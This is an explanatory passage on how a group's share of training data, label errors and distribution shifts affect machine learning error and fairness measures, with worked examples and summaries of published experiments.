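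The reason is that only the first term depends on how a fixed number of records is divided between groups, and that term has diminishing returns. An extra record from a small group affects fewer people in the target population, but it reduces their risk by more because the group has fewer records to begin with. At the best allocation, moving a record from one group to another no longer lowers the total, which means each group's share of the sample is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)).

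With p = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3. For a minority with 10% of the population, the best share of the data is 0.1^(2/3) / (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)), or about 19%. The theorem covers every group whose population share is at most one divided by the number of groups.

| Minority share of 10,000 records | Minority risk | Majority risk | Population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0916 | 0.0705 | 0.0726 |
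| 19% | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.0723 |
| 50% | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 |

These figures use the same constants as before, with σ² = 1. Overall risk barely changes between the three samples, but minority risk falls by almost a fifth from the first to the last. In real data, Rolf and colleagues also found that overall loss stayed fairly flat over the middle range of group shares, while the losses of individual groups could change considerably. A developer can therefore often choose a sample that is much better for the minority with little increase in average risk.

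The result depends on the constants being equal for both groups. If σ² is 0.25 for the minority and 1 for the majority, the minority's best share of the data is about 8%, slightly below its share of the population. The minority's records are less useful in this case because the model has less to learn from them.

### How well the law fits real data

Rolf and colleagues tested the law on five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions from older and younger patients, book reviews in two genres, online students with different levels of education, and the incomes of men and women. They trained models on many combinations of group size and total size, then fitted the formula with separate exponents for each group. The fitted curves followed the general trends in group loss.

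The fitted constants differed greatly between datasets. For the photographs, τ was close to 0, so a group's own records explained most of its performance. The exponent p was 0.47 for animals, so a hundredfold increase in animal pictures would shrink the first term by 89%. For women in the income data, p was 0.018, and a hundredfold increase in their records would shrink the term by only 8%.

The individual constants were much less certain than the curves, because quite different combinations of them fit the same points. This uncertainty affects sampling plans based on the law. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues fitted it to pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to find the mix of genres for a new sample of 40,000 that would minimise the higher of the two group losses. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of history books ranged from 0.002% to 82%, while the best share in hindsight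 was 7%. Any single recommendation could be badly wrong, but on average they still did better than equal or proportional sampling.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, followed the same fitting procedure on chest X-rays and got even less stable estimates. For one sex, the estimate of σ was 278 with a standard deviation of 647. They think this is probably because performance on some groups didn't improve at all as their share of the data rose, which leaves no curve to fit. They fitted straight lines instead, and proposed that a group's share matters more when the model's internal representations of the groups differ.

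The law also assumes that adding records from any group never hurts. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in their skin lesion data. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its lesions were benign. When they left that study out of training, the model's probability of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one in the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

The law is therefore more useful for explaining why results differ than for calculating how many records to collect. Its main practical lesson is that under-represented groups benefit most from extra records of their own when σ² is large, and applying it doesn't require precise constants. Rolf and colleagues also found that giving existing records more weight helped less than starting with a well-composed sample.

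### Bias, variance and noise

The scaling law doesn't show what makes up the remaining error δ or whether it can be reduced. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error into three parts.

*Noise* is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Two people with identical CVs may perform differently, and no model that uses only their CVs can predict the difference. *Bias*, in this statistical sense, is the difference between the best possible prediction and the typical prediction of models trained on many different samples. *Variance* is how much the individual models' predictions differ from that typical prediction.

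Suppose people with a certain CV have an average performance rating of 70, with a standard deviation of 10. A firm trains many models on different samples of the same size, and their predictions for that CV average 66, with a standard deviation of 5. The expected squared error is 100 from noise, 16 from bias and 25 from variance, for a total of 141. If ten times as much data cut the variance to 2.5, the error would fall to 118.5. Even with unlimited data, noise and bias would leave an error of 116.

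The gap between two groups divides in the same way, into a difference in noise, a difference in bias and a difference in variance. For right-or-wrong decisions the calculation needs one adjustment: where the typical model is wrong, variation between models can reduce the error. Each part has its own remedy:

| Part of the error | What can reduce it |
|---|---|
| Variance | More records, especially from the group with few |
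| Bias | A model flexible enough to fit both groups |
| Noise | New features that help predict the outcome |

More records of the same kind mainly reduce variance. Changing the group shares can also affect bias. In the example where everyone received the same number, raising the southerners' share from 10% to 50% cut their loss from 0.81 to 0.25 but raised the northerners' loss. The scaling law does not include this effect because it treats δ as fixed. A model with a separate answer for each region would lower the loss for both groups.

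Chen and colleagues applied their analysis to US census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000. When they increased the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between men and women in the false negative rate fell by 40%. That rate is the fraction of high earners the model misses, so its gap is the same size as the equal opportunity gap. From the fitted curves, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in the false negative rate and 8 points in the false positive rate.

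They then looked for people whose recorded features might not be enough to predict their income. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%, respectively. This may be because the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories might help, but more records would not.

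A group's share of the data can be a poor predictor of its error. In one study of intensive care patients, predictions of death had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data. White patients made up 71%.

The three parts are hard to measure separately. A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on random resamples of the data and comparing its predictions for each group. But *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that noise and bias are defined relative to the best possible model, which is usually unknown. A large variance for one group is good evidence that more records from that group would reduce its error. If the variance is small and the error is high, the developer may not know whether to change the model or the features.

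Variance can also make a small study misleading. Zhioua and Binkytė (2023), in *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning*, predicted law students' grades from samples of different sizes. With fewer than about 20 records, variance was large enough to reverse the apparent direction of the gap between men and women.

In another experiment, they kept 100 men from a Dutch census in the training data and raised the number of women, chosen at random, from 2 to 100. The gaps between men and women in true positive rate, false positive rate and overall error all grew, and the model relied more on sex. When they added only women with positive outcomes, the gaps shrank. This suggests that the random additions had taught the model that positive outcomes were less common among women. Extra records can widen a fairness gap by improving the model's estimate of a difference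 between groups, which it then uses in its predictions. The experiment used very small samples, so it is weak evidence about what happens with thousands of records.

### A limit on error in a new population

All of these results assume that the training data include at least some of the group. A firm with only northern records needs to know how badly its model could do in the south. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit. They call the population that supplied the training data the source, and the one where the model will be used the target. Apart from an allowance for estimating the distance from samples, the limit is:

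target error ≤ source error + distance + λ

The *distance* is based on how often two models of the chosen type, such as two linear classifiers, disagree with each other. It is the largest difference, over all such pairs, between their rate of disagreement in the source and their rate in the target. It ignores differences between the populations that could never affect such models' decisions. Estimating it requires CVs from both regions but no outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two sets of CVs apart.

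The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates across the two populations that any single model of that type can achieve. If the best shared model is wrong for 3% of northerners and 4% of southerners, λ is 0.07. With a source error of 5% and a distance of 0.10, the southern error rate can't exceed 22%.

The proof compares the firm's model with the best shared model. The firm's model can be wrong about a southerner only if the shared model is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement about southerners is at most their rate for northerners plus the distance. They can disagree about a northerner only if at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the limit.

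This upper limit on error is often loose. In an experiment on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, the distance alone was above 0.5 for some pairs of products, so the limit was higher than the error rate of random guessing. Even so, models trained on products more distant from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible in this experiment, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product.

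### Why more source data can't fix a relationship shift

In a relationship shift, λ can be large. Suppose 40% of applicants in each of two countries hold a diploma with the same name, and their CVs are otherwise alike. In the first country, everyone with the diploma can do the job and nobody else can. In the second, nobody can do the job. A model given only the CV has to treat diploma holders the same way in both countries. Accepting them is wrong for 40% of applicants in the second country and rejecting them is wrong for 40% in the first, so no model can bring the sum of the two error rates below 0.40.

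A model trained in the first country will learn to accept diploma holders. Its source error is 0, and the distance is also 0 because CVs have the same distribution in both countries. Its error in the second country is 40%, which equals the limit. A million more records from the first country would not reduce that error, because diploma holders would be qualified in those records too.

*Lecture 2*, a set of slides from Columbia University (Tian, 2024), gives a version of the limit that includes the number of source records. Only one term shrinks as that number grows, in proportion to one over its square root. Quadrupling the records would halve that term but would not change the terms for the difference in features and the difference in what the features mean.

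The firm can't estimate λ without outcomes from the target, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that a model may not transfer even when the distance is zero. Adding the country as a feature doesn't solve the problem. It lets a model treat the two diplomas differently, so λ could fall to 0, but it also raises the distance to its maximum of 1, because two models could then agree about everyone in the first country and disagree about everyone in the second.

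With enough outcomes from the second country, the firm may do better to discard its old records. Ben-David and colleagues calculate when this happens for a linear classifier with 1,600 word features and a combined distance and λ of about 0.7. Once there are about 3,130 target records, their limit on error is lowest when training ignores the source records, even if there are infinitely many of them. By then, the sampling error from using only target records is smaller than the error that the mismatched source records would add.

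## Theory: how fairness measures move when group shares change

A firm may use a model on a population whose group shares differ from those in the training data. If nothing else differs (a composition shift), the model's error rate within each group stays the same, and only the overall figures change. The model used by the firm that recruited only in the north is wrong for 5% of northerners and 35% of southerners. If southerners rise from 10% of the firm's applicants to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 8% to 20%, but the gap between the regions stays at 30 percentage points.

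The demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap also stay the same when the model moves to a place with different group shares, because they compare rates calculated within each group. However, the move does change how many people the unfairness affects.

This holds only while the firm keeps the same cut-off score. An employer with a fixed number of interview places has to raise or lower the cut-off as the pool of applicants changes, which can change each group's acceptance rate by a different amount.

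### Fairness as stability

Suppose a model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall acceptance rate is 0.8(1 − π) + 0.4π, or 0.8 − 0.4π. The rate is 76% when the second group's share is 10%, and 44% when its share is 90%.

Taturyan and colleagues, who give this example, point out that the line's slope, 0.4, is the demographic parity gap. If the model accepted both groups at the same rate, the line would be flat. They therefore propose defining fairness as stability. A model is *ε-stable* if no population change of a specified kind shifts the distribution of its predictions by more than ε.

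Each fairness criterion limits how much a model's output responds to a particular kind of change. For demographic parity, the change is in the group shares of the whole population, and for equal opportunity, it is in the group shares among qualified people. If a model accepts 80% of qualified men and 75% of qualified women, its overall true positive rate is 0.80 − 0.05π, where π is now women's share of qualified people. The slope, −0.05, is the equal opportunity gap. For *individual fairness*, which requires similar predictions for similar people, the change is a small difference in one person's features.

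For the two group measures, this definition is equivalent to the usual one. But when we look at the whole line, we also consider its height, not just its slope. A model with almost no gap between groups might still accept far more people in a new region than the firm had planned.

Taturyan and colleagues' training method, STABLE, controls both. The developer chooses a target acceptance rate, such as the average rate of an ordinary model, and a range of group shares that might occur where the model is used. They then train 30 models on the same records, weighting the records each time as if the groups had different shares. If women make up 20% of the records and the assumed share is 50%, each woman's record counts 2.5 times and each man's 0.625 times.

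The final model is a weighted average of these models and a few others, including one that accepts everyone and one that accepts nobody. An optimiser picks the weights that give the lowest average loss while keeping the acceptance rate close to the target at 60 different group shares. Once in use, the model doesn't need anyone's group as an input.

In one test, models trained on data from 80,000 Californians predicted who had high incomes in 11 other states, where the share of White residents ranged from 68% to 95%. The table compares STABLE with ordinary training and with two standard ways of enforcing demographic parity.

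| Method | Average accuracy | Average demographic parity gap | Largest distance from target rate in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| Fairness constraint during training | 76.0% | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 0.052 | 0.015 |

The two standard methods reduced the gap between groups but left overall rates further from the target than ordinary training did. STABLE did well on both measures in this test, but on an older set of census income records it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the limit on the demographic parity gap was strict.

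The same test shows that the states differed in more than their group shares. If only the shares had changed, the slope of the positive rate across states would have matched the gap between groups. For ordinary training, the gap was 0.122 and the slope was 0.041. For adjustment after training, the gap was 0.040 and the slope was 0.217. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between states do not exactly follow their assumption.

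### When qualified people become more or less common

In a prevalence shift, the fraction of a group that is qualified (its prevalence) changes, but the qualified people have the same mix of CVs as before. A fixed model therefore gives them the same mix of scores and accepts the same fraction of them. The same is true of unqualified people. Asiaee and Aryan conclude that the true and false positive rates of every group carry over to the new population, so a model that satisfied equalised odds before the shift still does.

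Acceptance rates do not carry over. If *q* is the prevalence in a group, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then:

acceptance rate = *q* × TPR + (1 − *q*) × FPR

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both men and women, and half of each group is qualified. The model accepts 50% of each group. If the qualified share of women falls to 30%, the same model accepts 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of them, which creates a demographic parity gap of 12 percentage points.

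A third measure, *predictive parity*, requires the same share of accepted people to be qualified in each group. This also fails in the example, where 80% of accepted men are qualified but only 63% (0.24 / 0.38) of accepted women are.

| Prevalence | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted people who are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 62% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 31% |

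The acceptance rate falls by 12 percentage points from each row to the next, while the last column falls by a larger amount each time. The model's accuracy is 80% in every row, so a firm that monitored only accuracy by group would miss both changes.

People may disagree about whether the 12-point gap is a fault. The model still treats equally qualified men and women alike, as equalised odds requires. But someone who chose demographic parity because they distrust the records of who is qualified has no reason to accept that the fall in recorded prevalence justifies the gap.

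### Why demographic parity rarely survives a prevalence shift

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a fixed model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after a prevalence shift only in special cases. Let *D* be the difference between a group's true and false positive rates. The group's acceptance rate is FPR + *qD*, so a change in prevalence moves it by *D* times that change. If two groups had equal acceptance rates before the shift and have equal rates after it, both rates must have moved by the same amount:

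(change in *q*₁) × *D*₁ = (change in *q*₂) × *D*₂

One exception is a model for which *D* is zero in both groups. Such a model accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is useless for selection. The other exception is a shift in which the change in prevalence multiplied by *D* happens to be the same in both groups. If *D* is 0.6 for both men and women, prevalence must change by the same number of points in each group. If *D* is 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women, a fall of 10 points among men must come with a fall of 20 points among women.

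A gap in acceptance rates can open even when prevalence changes by the same proportion in both groups. Suppose *D* is 0.6 in both groups and prevalence halves, from 40% to 20% among men and from 20% to 10% among women. The men's acceptance rate falls by 12 percentage points and the women's by 6, which opens a gap of 6 points.

The theorem rules out exact parity, but few firms would insist on that. The same formula also gives the size of the gap, which matters more in practice. If *D* is 0.6 and prevalence changes by 5 points more in one group than in the other, a gap of only 3 points opens.

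Predictive parity is also easily lost. Asiaee and Aryan's formula for predictive parity implies that it continues to hold only if the odds of being qualified, *q*/(1 − *q*), change by the same factor in both groups.

### Correcting the cut-offs without new outcomes

A firm that wants demographic parity in a new region can change its cut-offs. Asiaee and Aryan propose a way to do this using only the new applicants' CVs and group membership, so the firm doesn't have to wait to learn who does the job well.

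The first step is to estimate the new prevalence in each group. The firm knows the model's true and false positive rates from its old records, and can count how many new applicants the model accepts. If it accepts 38% of women, then 0.38 = 0.2 + 0.6*q*, so *q* is 0.3. Another method corrects the scores using a guess at the prevalence, averages the corrected scores to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

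The second step corrects each person's score, which should be an estimate of their probability of being qualified. If prevalence has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, the weight on being qualified is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the weight on being unqualified is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. A woman with an old score of 0.7 now gets (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 1.4 × 0.3) = 0.5.

The firm then tries a range of acceptance rates. For each rate, it finds the cut-off for each group that accepts that fraction of its applicants, and estimates the resulting errors. A group's estimated error rate is *q*(1 − TPR) + (1 − *q*)FPR, which the firm can again calculate without new outcome data. The firm adopts the acceptance rate with the lowest estimated error overall.

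Asiaee and Aryan tested the procedure on census income records, with men and women as the groups. They resampled the records to vary the prevalence of high incomes in each group. When 15% of one group and 40% of the other had high incomes, the procedure cut the demographic parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. When the prevalences were 20% and 25%, the gap fell from 0.149 to 0.004 and accuracy from 85.5% to 85.0%. Parity reduces accuracy less when the groups' prevalences are closer. In simulated data, about 500 new people per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05.

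Correcting the scores did little to narrow these gaps. In the simulation, the full procedure left a gap of 0.020, while choosing separate cut-offs on the uncorrected scores left 0.023. This is because the correction never changes the order of people within a group, so the top 40% of women are the same either way. The corrected scores are useful mainly for choosing the acceptance rate.

Restoring demographic parity worsens equalised odds. In the same simulation, it raised the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates from 0.029 to about 0.15. Equalised odds would have carried over if the firm had not changed the model.

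The procedure also depends on qualified people having the same mix of CVs in both places. Suppose southern women are as likely to be qualified as northern women, but describe their experience in words that the model scores lower. The model accepts 38% of them, and the firm wrongly infers that prevalence is 0.3. Its new cut-offs will still equalise acceptance rates, since the firm can count those directly, but its estimate of the error rate will be wrong. The census experiment could not reveal this problem, because resampling within each group and outcome makes the assumption true.

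### Limits on how much fairness can change

A firm often doesn't know what the new population will be like, but can say roughly how different it might be. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how unfair a fixed model could become in the worst case. They measure differences between groups without weighting by group size, so a change in group shares alone doesn't affect the measured unfairness.

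For a prevalence shift with two groups, their limit on the demographic parity gap is:

new gap ≤ old gap + *B*₁*D*₁ + *B*₂*D*₂

Here *B* is the largest change in prevalence that the firm thinks possible in a group, and *D* is again the difference between the true and false positive rates. Suppose the old gap is zero, *D* is 0.6 in both groups, and prevalence might change by up to 20 points among women and 10 among men. The new gap can't exceed 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, and it reaches 0.18 only if prevalence moves in opposite directions in the two groups. If prevalence falls by the full amount in both, the gap is 0.06.

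The formula implies a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A model that separates qualified from unqualified people well has a large *D*, so its acceptance rates shift more when prevalence changes. A model that decides at random has a *D* of zero, so a change in prevalence never creates a demographic parity gap.

Chen and colleagues derive a second limit for a *covariate shift*, in which the mix of features within a group changes but people with given features are as likely to be qualified as before. For each group, they divide the frequency of each kind of CV in the new population by its frequency in the old one. If *V* is the variance of this ratio across the old population and *β* is the group's old acceptance rate, the group can add at most √(*β*(1 − *β*)*V*) to the gap.

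Suppose the model accepts half of a group. In the new population, half of the group's CVs become 1.4 times as common and the other half 0.6 times as common. The variance of these ratios is 0.16, so the limit is √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.20. The acceptance rate rises by the full 20 points, from 50% to 70%, if the CVs that became more common are exactly the ones the model accepts. The limit is smaller for groups with acceptance rates near 0% or 100%.

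They compared these limits with US census survey data on about 1.6 million people from 2014 to 2018. Their models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and they measured the gap between men and women. Between states, features such as race and working hours appeared to have shifted far more than the outcome, so they used the covariate limit. Within a state from 2014 to 2018, the outcome appeared to have shifted more, so they used the prevalence limit.

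The prevalence limit worked reasonably well. It was higher than the actual change in the demographic parity gap, as it should be, and of the same order of magnitude. The covariate limit on that gap was useful only for some choices of cut-off. These results are evidence that the limits can be informative, but because neither assumption held exactly in the data, they don't show that a firm can rely on the limits as guarantees. Chen and colleagues add that when both kinds of shift happen together, a firm can't combine the two limits without knowing more about the populations in between.

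### Refusing to return a model

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) takes a stricter approach. Its algorithm, Shifty, returns a model only if it can guarantee with high confidence that the model will meet a chosen fairness limit at the group shares the user expects.

Such a guarantee is useful because a composition shift can change the gap between some groups, though not between those whose shares are changing. Suppose a model accepts 50% of men of all ages, 50% of women under 50 and 30% of women over 50. If 10% of applicants of each sex are over 50, the model accepts 48% of women, a gap of 2 points. If 40% are over 50, it accepts 42% of women and the gap is 8 points, which a firm that checked only the first population would not expect.

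Shifty trains a candidate model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest, weighting the test records to match the expected shares. It then calculates an upper confidence limit on the candidate's unfairness. Suppose the user allows a gap of 0.05. If the estimated gap is 0.02 with a margin of 0.04, the upper limit is 0.06 and Shifty returns no model. Four times as many test records would roughly halve the margin, and the same model would pass. If the user can give only a range of possible shares, the model has to pass at the worst shares in that range.

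This protection can reduce accuracy or leave a firm without a model. When Taturyan and colleagues ran Shifty with a range of shares, it returned no model in up to five of ten runs at some fairness limits on two standard datasets, one on income and one on reoffending. In their test of Californian models in other states, Shifty's models had an average demographic parity gap of only 0.006, but their accuracy was 65%, ten percentage points below ordinary training. On the reoffending data, accuracy stayed close to 50%. When Shifty returns no model, the firm still learns that it has too little data, or too poor a model, to support the promise it wanted to make.

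### Real shifts mix several kinds

Each of these guarantees assumes that one part of the data changes while the rest stays fixed. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, most real shifts are *compound*, meaning several parts change at once. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, argue that developers should find out which parts have changed before choosing a remedy.

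They list conditions under which each fairness measure carries over between two sites. The demographic parity gap carries over if the mix of features within each group is the same at both sites. Equalised odds carries over if the mix of features is the same among people with the same group and outcome. Applied to four simple shifts, these conditions give the following results:

| What changes | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds |
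|---|---|---|
| Only the group shares | Stays the same | Carries over |
| How common the positive outcome is within a group (prevalence shift) | Can change | Carries over |
| The mix of features within a group, but not what they mean (covariate shift) | Can change | Can fail |
| What the features mean, but not their mix | Stays the same | Can fail |

The last row shows that demographic parity can fail as a warning sign. When the diploma qualifies people in one country but not in another, the model's acceptance rates and demographic parity gap stay the same, although nobody it accepts in the second country can do the job.

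To find out which parts of the data have changed, Schrouff and colleagues first draw a diagram of what causes what. For skin disease, they assume that age and sex affect which conditions people have, and that age, sex and condition all affect how the photographs look. They then test whether each part differs between sites in ways its causes don't explain.

For example, a site with older patients will see different skin conditions even if people of the same age are equally healthy at both sites. The analysis therefore weights the patients so that the two sites match in age and sex before comparing their conditions. The weights come from a classifier that predicts a patient's site from age and sex. The analysis repeats the weighted comparison on many random resamples to judge whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce. To compare photographs, it also matches the sites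 on the condition, and summarises each case by the predictions of a model trained at the first site.

The test falsely detected a difference between random halves of the same dataset about 5% of the time, as intended. It also detected a shift created by removing some younger patients with one condition. But the test compares only averages, so it can miss other differences. It also depends on the diagram being right and needs some outcomes from the new site.

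They used it to investigate a model that identified skin conditions from photographs. The model was trained on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states. There, its top three guesses included the correct condition about equally often for all age groups, with a largest gap of 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points.

The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. If only the shares of the age groups had changed, the gap between the groups would have stayed at about one point. The test detected changes in the other parts of the data too, and none of the conditions for fairness to carry over held. After adjustment for age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed significantly in frequency. Photographs of patients with the same condition also differed between the two countries. For older women with one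 common benign growth, the typical case had three photographs in the United States and five in Colombia.

Schrouff and colleagues found that the fairness of a second model changed between units of a single Boston hospital. The model predicted which patients would stay in intensive care longer than three days. They used records of 17,641 patients from general units, 80% for training and the rest for tuning and testing, and then ran the model on 10,442 patients from two cardiac units. The gap in accuracy between men and women grew from 1 percentage point in the general units to 2.7 in the cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but comparing only its size would miss a reversal. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those for whom the model performed worse in the general units, and among those for whom it performed better in the cardiac units.

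## Experiments that remove or add a group in training

When a model is used in a new hospital or country, many things change at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra error comes from a group's small share of the training data. To isolate that cause, some researchers set aside a test sample from one dataset, then train the same kind of model several times on the remaining records, changing only how many come from one group. They test every model on the same sample, so any difference in results beyond chance must come from the training data.

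### Missing records compared with wrong labels

Ceccon and colleagues ran eight tests of this kind on seven datasets, using one dataset twice. In each test they removed 20%, 80% or all of a historically disadvantaged group's training records. In separate runs they kept every record but introduced label bias by changing some of the group's positive labels to negative. They trained each model ten times.

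The table shows the average equal opportunity gap. The last column gives proxy strength, which runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1.

| Outcome and groups | Full data | Group removed | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| High income, married and unmarried | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
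| No reoffending, white and Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Low crime, white and other communities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, white and other people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Good credit, over 25 and younger | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.998 |
| Skin condition, light and dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

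The first six rows come from logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, and the last two from neural networks.

Removing a group completely widened the gap significantly in only two tests, which compared men and women on income and on chest X-rays. In the income data, keeping 20% of the women was enough to prevent the harm, with a gap of only 0.09. With all the women removed, the model found 41% of high-earning women, down from 53%, while the rate for men stayed at about 62%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell only from 77% to 76% for the whole test sample, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the loss.

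Ceccon and colleagues do not test why women's absence mattered here. One possible reason is that the income data include whether someone is a husband or a wife. A model trained only on men can learn that husbands often have high incomes, but not that wives do.

Removing a group from the training data sometimes raised its true positive rate. When the training data had no unmarried people, the model correctly identified 37% of unmarried high earners, up from 29%. Only 7% of unmarried people in the data have high incomes, compared with 45% of married people, so a model trained on both groups learns to give unmarried people low scores. A model trained only on married people doesn't learn this difference and predicts high incomes for more unmarried people, presumably including more who don't have them.

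Wrong labels usually did more damage than missing records. About 11% of the women in the income data had high incomes. Mislabelling a fifth of that group changed only about 2% of the women's records but widened the gap as much as removing every woman. Mislabelling 20% of positives significantly widened the gap in four of the eight tests, and mislabelling all of them did so in six.

The contrast depends partly on the measure. Changing positive labels to negative teaches a model to miss positive cases, which is the error the equal opportunity gap detects. When measured by the gap in balanced accuracy, complete removal did slightly more harm than 20% mislabelling in both sets of medical images. There is also no common scale for comparing an amount of missing records with an amount of wrong labels.

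The gap between groups can also stay stable while a model gets much worse for both. When Ceccon and colleagues mislabelled all the Black defendants who had not reoffended, the gap between Black and white defendants barely changed. But the share of non-reoffenders the model correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants. Another type of model identified none in either group, so its gap was zero.

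### When it is better to leave a group out

Suppose 60% of both male and female applicants with a certain qualification can do a job well. A firm's managers have recorded a fifth of the capable women as poor performers, so the recorded success rate is 60% for men and 48% for women. The firm accepts anyone whose predicted chance of success is above 50%.

If the model can tell women's CVs from men's, it accepts the men and rejects the women. If the firm had left women out of the training data, the model would have predicted 60% for everyone and accepted both groups. It would also have accepted both if it couldn't tell the CVs apart, because with equal numbers of men and women it would have predicted 54% for everyone.

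Ceccon and colleagues tested this by combining the two faults. With 20% of the disadvantaged group's positives mislabelled, leaving the group out entirely narrowed the equal opportunity gap in six of the eight tests. The largest improvement was 0.13, for unmarried people, and the other five were smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment shows that adding badly labelled records can be worse than adding none, but not that it usually is. Leaving a group out works only if the rule learned from everyone else also suits that group.

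The example also shows why proxies matter, since a model can apply a harsher rule to women only if something in the data indicates which people are women. In the table, the four tests with proxy strength above 0.9 have the four largest gaps when all positives are mislabelled. Ceccon and colleagues then removed the strongest proxies one at a time, and the same wrong labels widened the gap less.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a similar pattern in medical images. For each combination of dataset and attribute, the researchers trained ten models on correct labels and ten on labels that under-diagnosed one group. They found no significant loss in performance where a classifier scored below 0.9 at telling the groups apart. In these cases, the correct labels of the other group mostly outweighed the wrong ones. Above 0.9, performance for the under-diagnosed group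 fell further as the groups became easier to distinguish.

Label errors can also harm a small group more than a large one. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to recognise dense breast tissue on mammograms from three makes of scanner, which a classifier could tell apart perfectly. For one make at a time, they mislabelled images from 30% of the patients in one density category. When the errors were in images from Fujifilm, which supplied 2.7% of the total, the true positive rate for Fujifilm images fell from 92% to 75% and the rates for the other makes barely changed. The rate for Hologic, which supplied 89% of the images, fell by less than two percentage points when its images were mislabelled.

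But that small loss depended on choosing the cut-off score with correct labels. Stanley and colleagues set the cut-off so that the model wrongly called 10% of non-dense images dense in a separate validation sample. When that sample had the same labelling errors, many correct decisions looked like false alarms, so the cut-off rose and the Hologic rate fell to 52%. In another run, they assigned images to groups at random so that no model could tell the groups apart. Biased labels in both the training and validation samples then lowered every group's rate from about 91% to 83%, with almost no gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) also concludes that how easily groups can be told apart determines whether wrong labels create a gap or lower performance for everyone.

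Wrong labels in the test sample can distort the measured gap between groups. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), a model was worse at outlining anatomy in younger patients. The gap was 0.056 with the original labels and 0.040 with corrected ones, so the original labels overstated it by 40%. The gap remained when each age group had the same numbers of easy and hard training cases. Ceccon and colleagues tested their models on random samples of the original data, which would retain any label bias it contained.

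### How more records can widen a gap

Zhioua and Binkytė distinguish two effects that people often call sampling bias. *Sample size bias* is the change in the gap between groups caused by having too few records overall, when the group shares match the population. *Under-representation bias* is the change caused by having the wrong group shares, when the total number of records stays the same. Both compare the measured gap with a reference gap, so under-representation bias can be negative. For example, a sample with too few women can produce a smaller gap than a representative sample.

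To measure the second effect, they drew samples of 1,000 records and varied the protected group's share from under 1% to over 99%. The gaps in true and false positive rates moved away from the reference as the group's share diverged from its share of the population, mostly when the share was very low or very high. Gaps in overall error rate were more stable, perhaps because a rise in one kind of error can offset a fall in the other.

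This helps explain their finding that gaps widened as they added women to a sample of 100 men. Suppose that among people with a certain CV, 55% of men and 45% of women have a positive outcome, and the model accepts anyone with a predicted chance above 50%. With only two women in the data, the model has little evidence of a difference, so it predicts about 55% for everyone and accepts both groups. With 100 women, it learns to predict 45% for women and rejects them all. The error rate for these women falls from 55% to 45%, but their true positive rate falls from 100% to zero.

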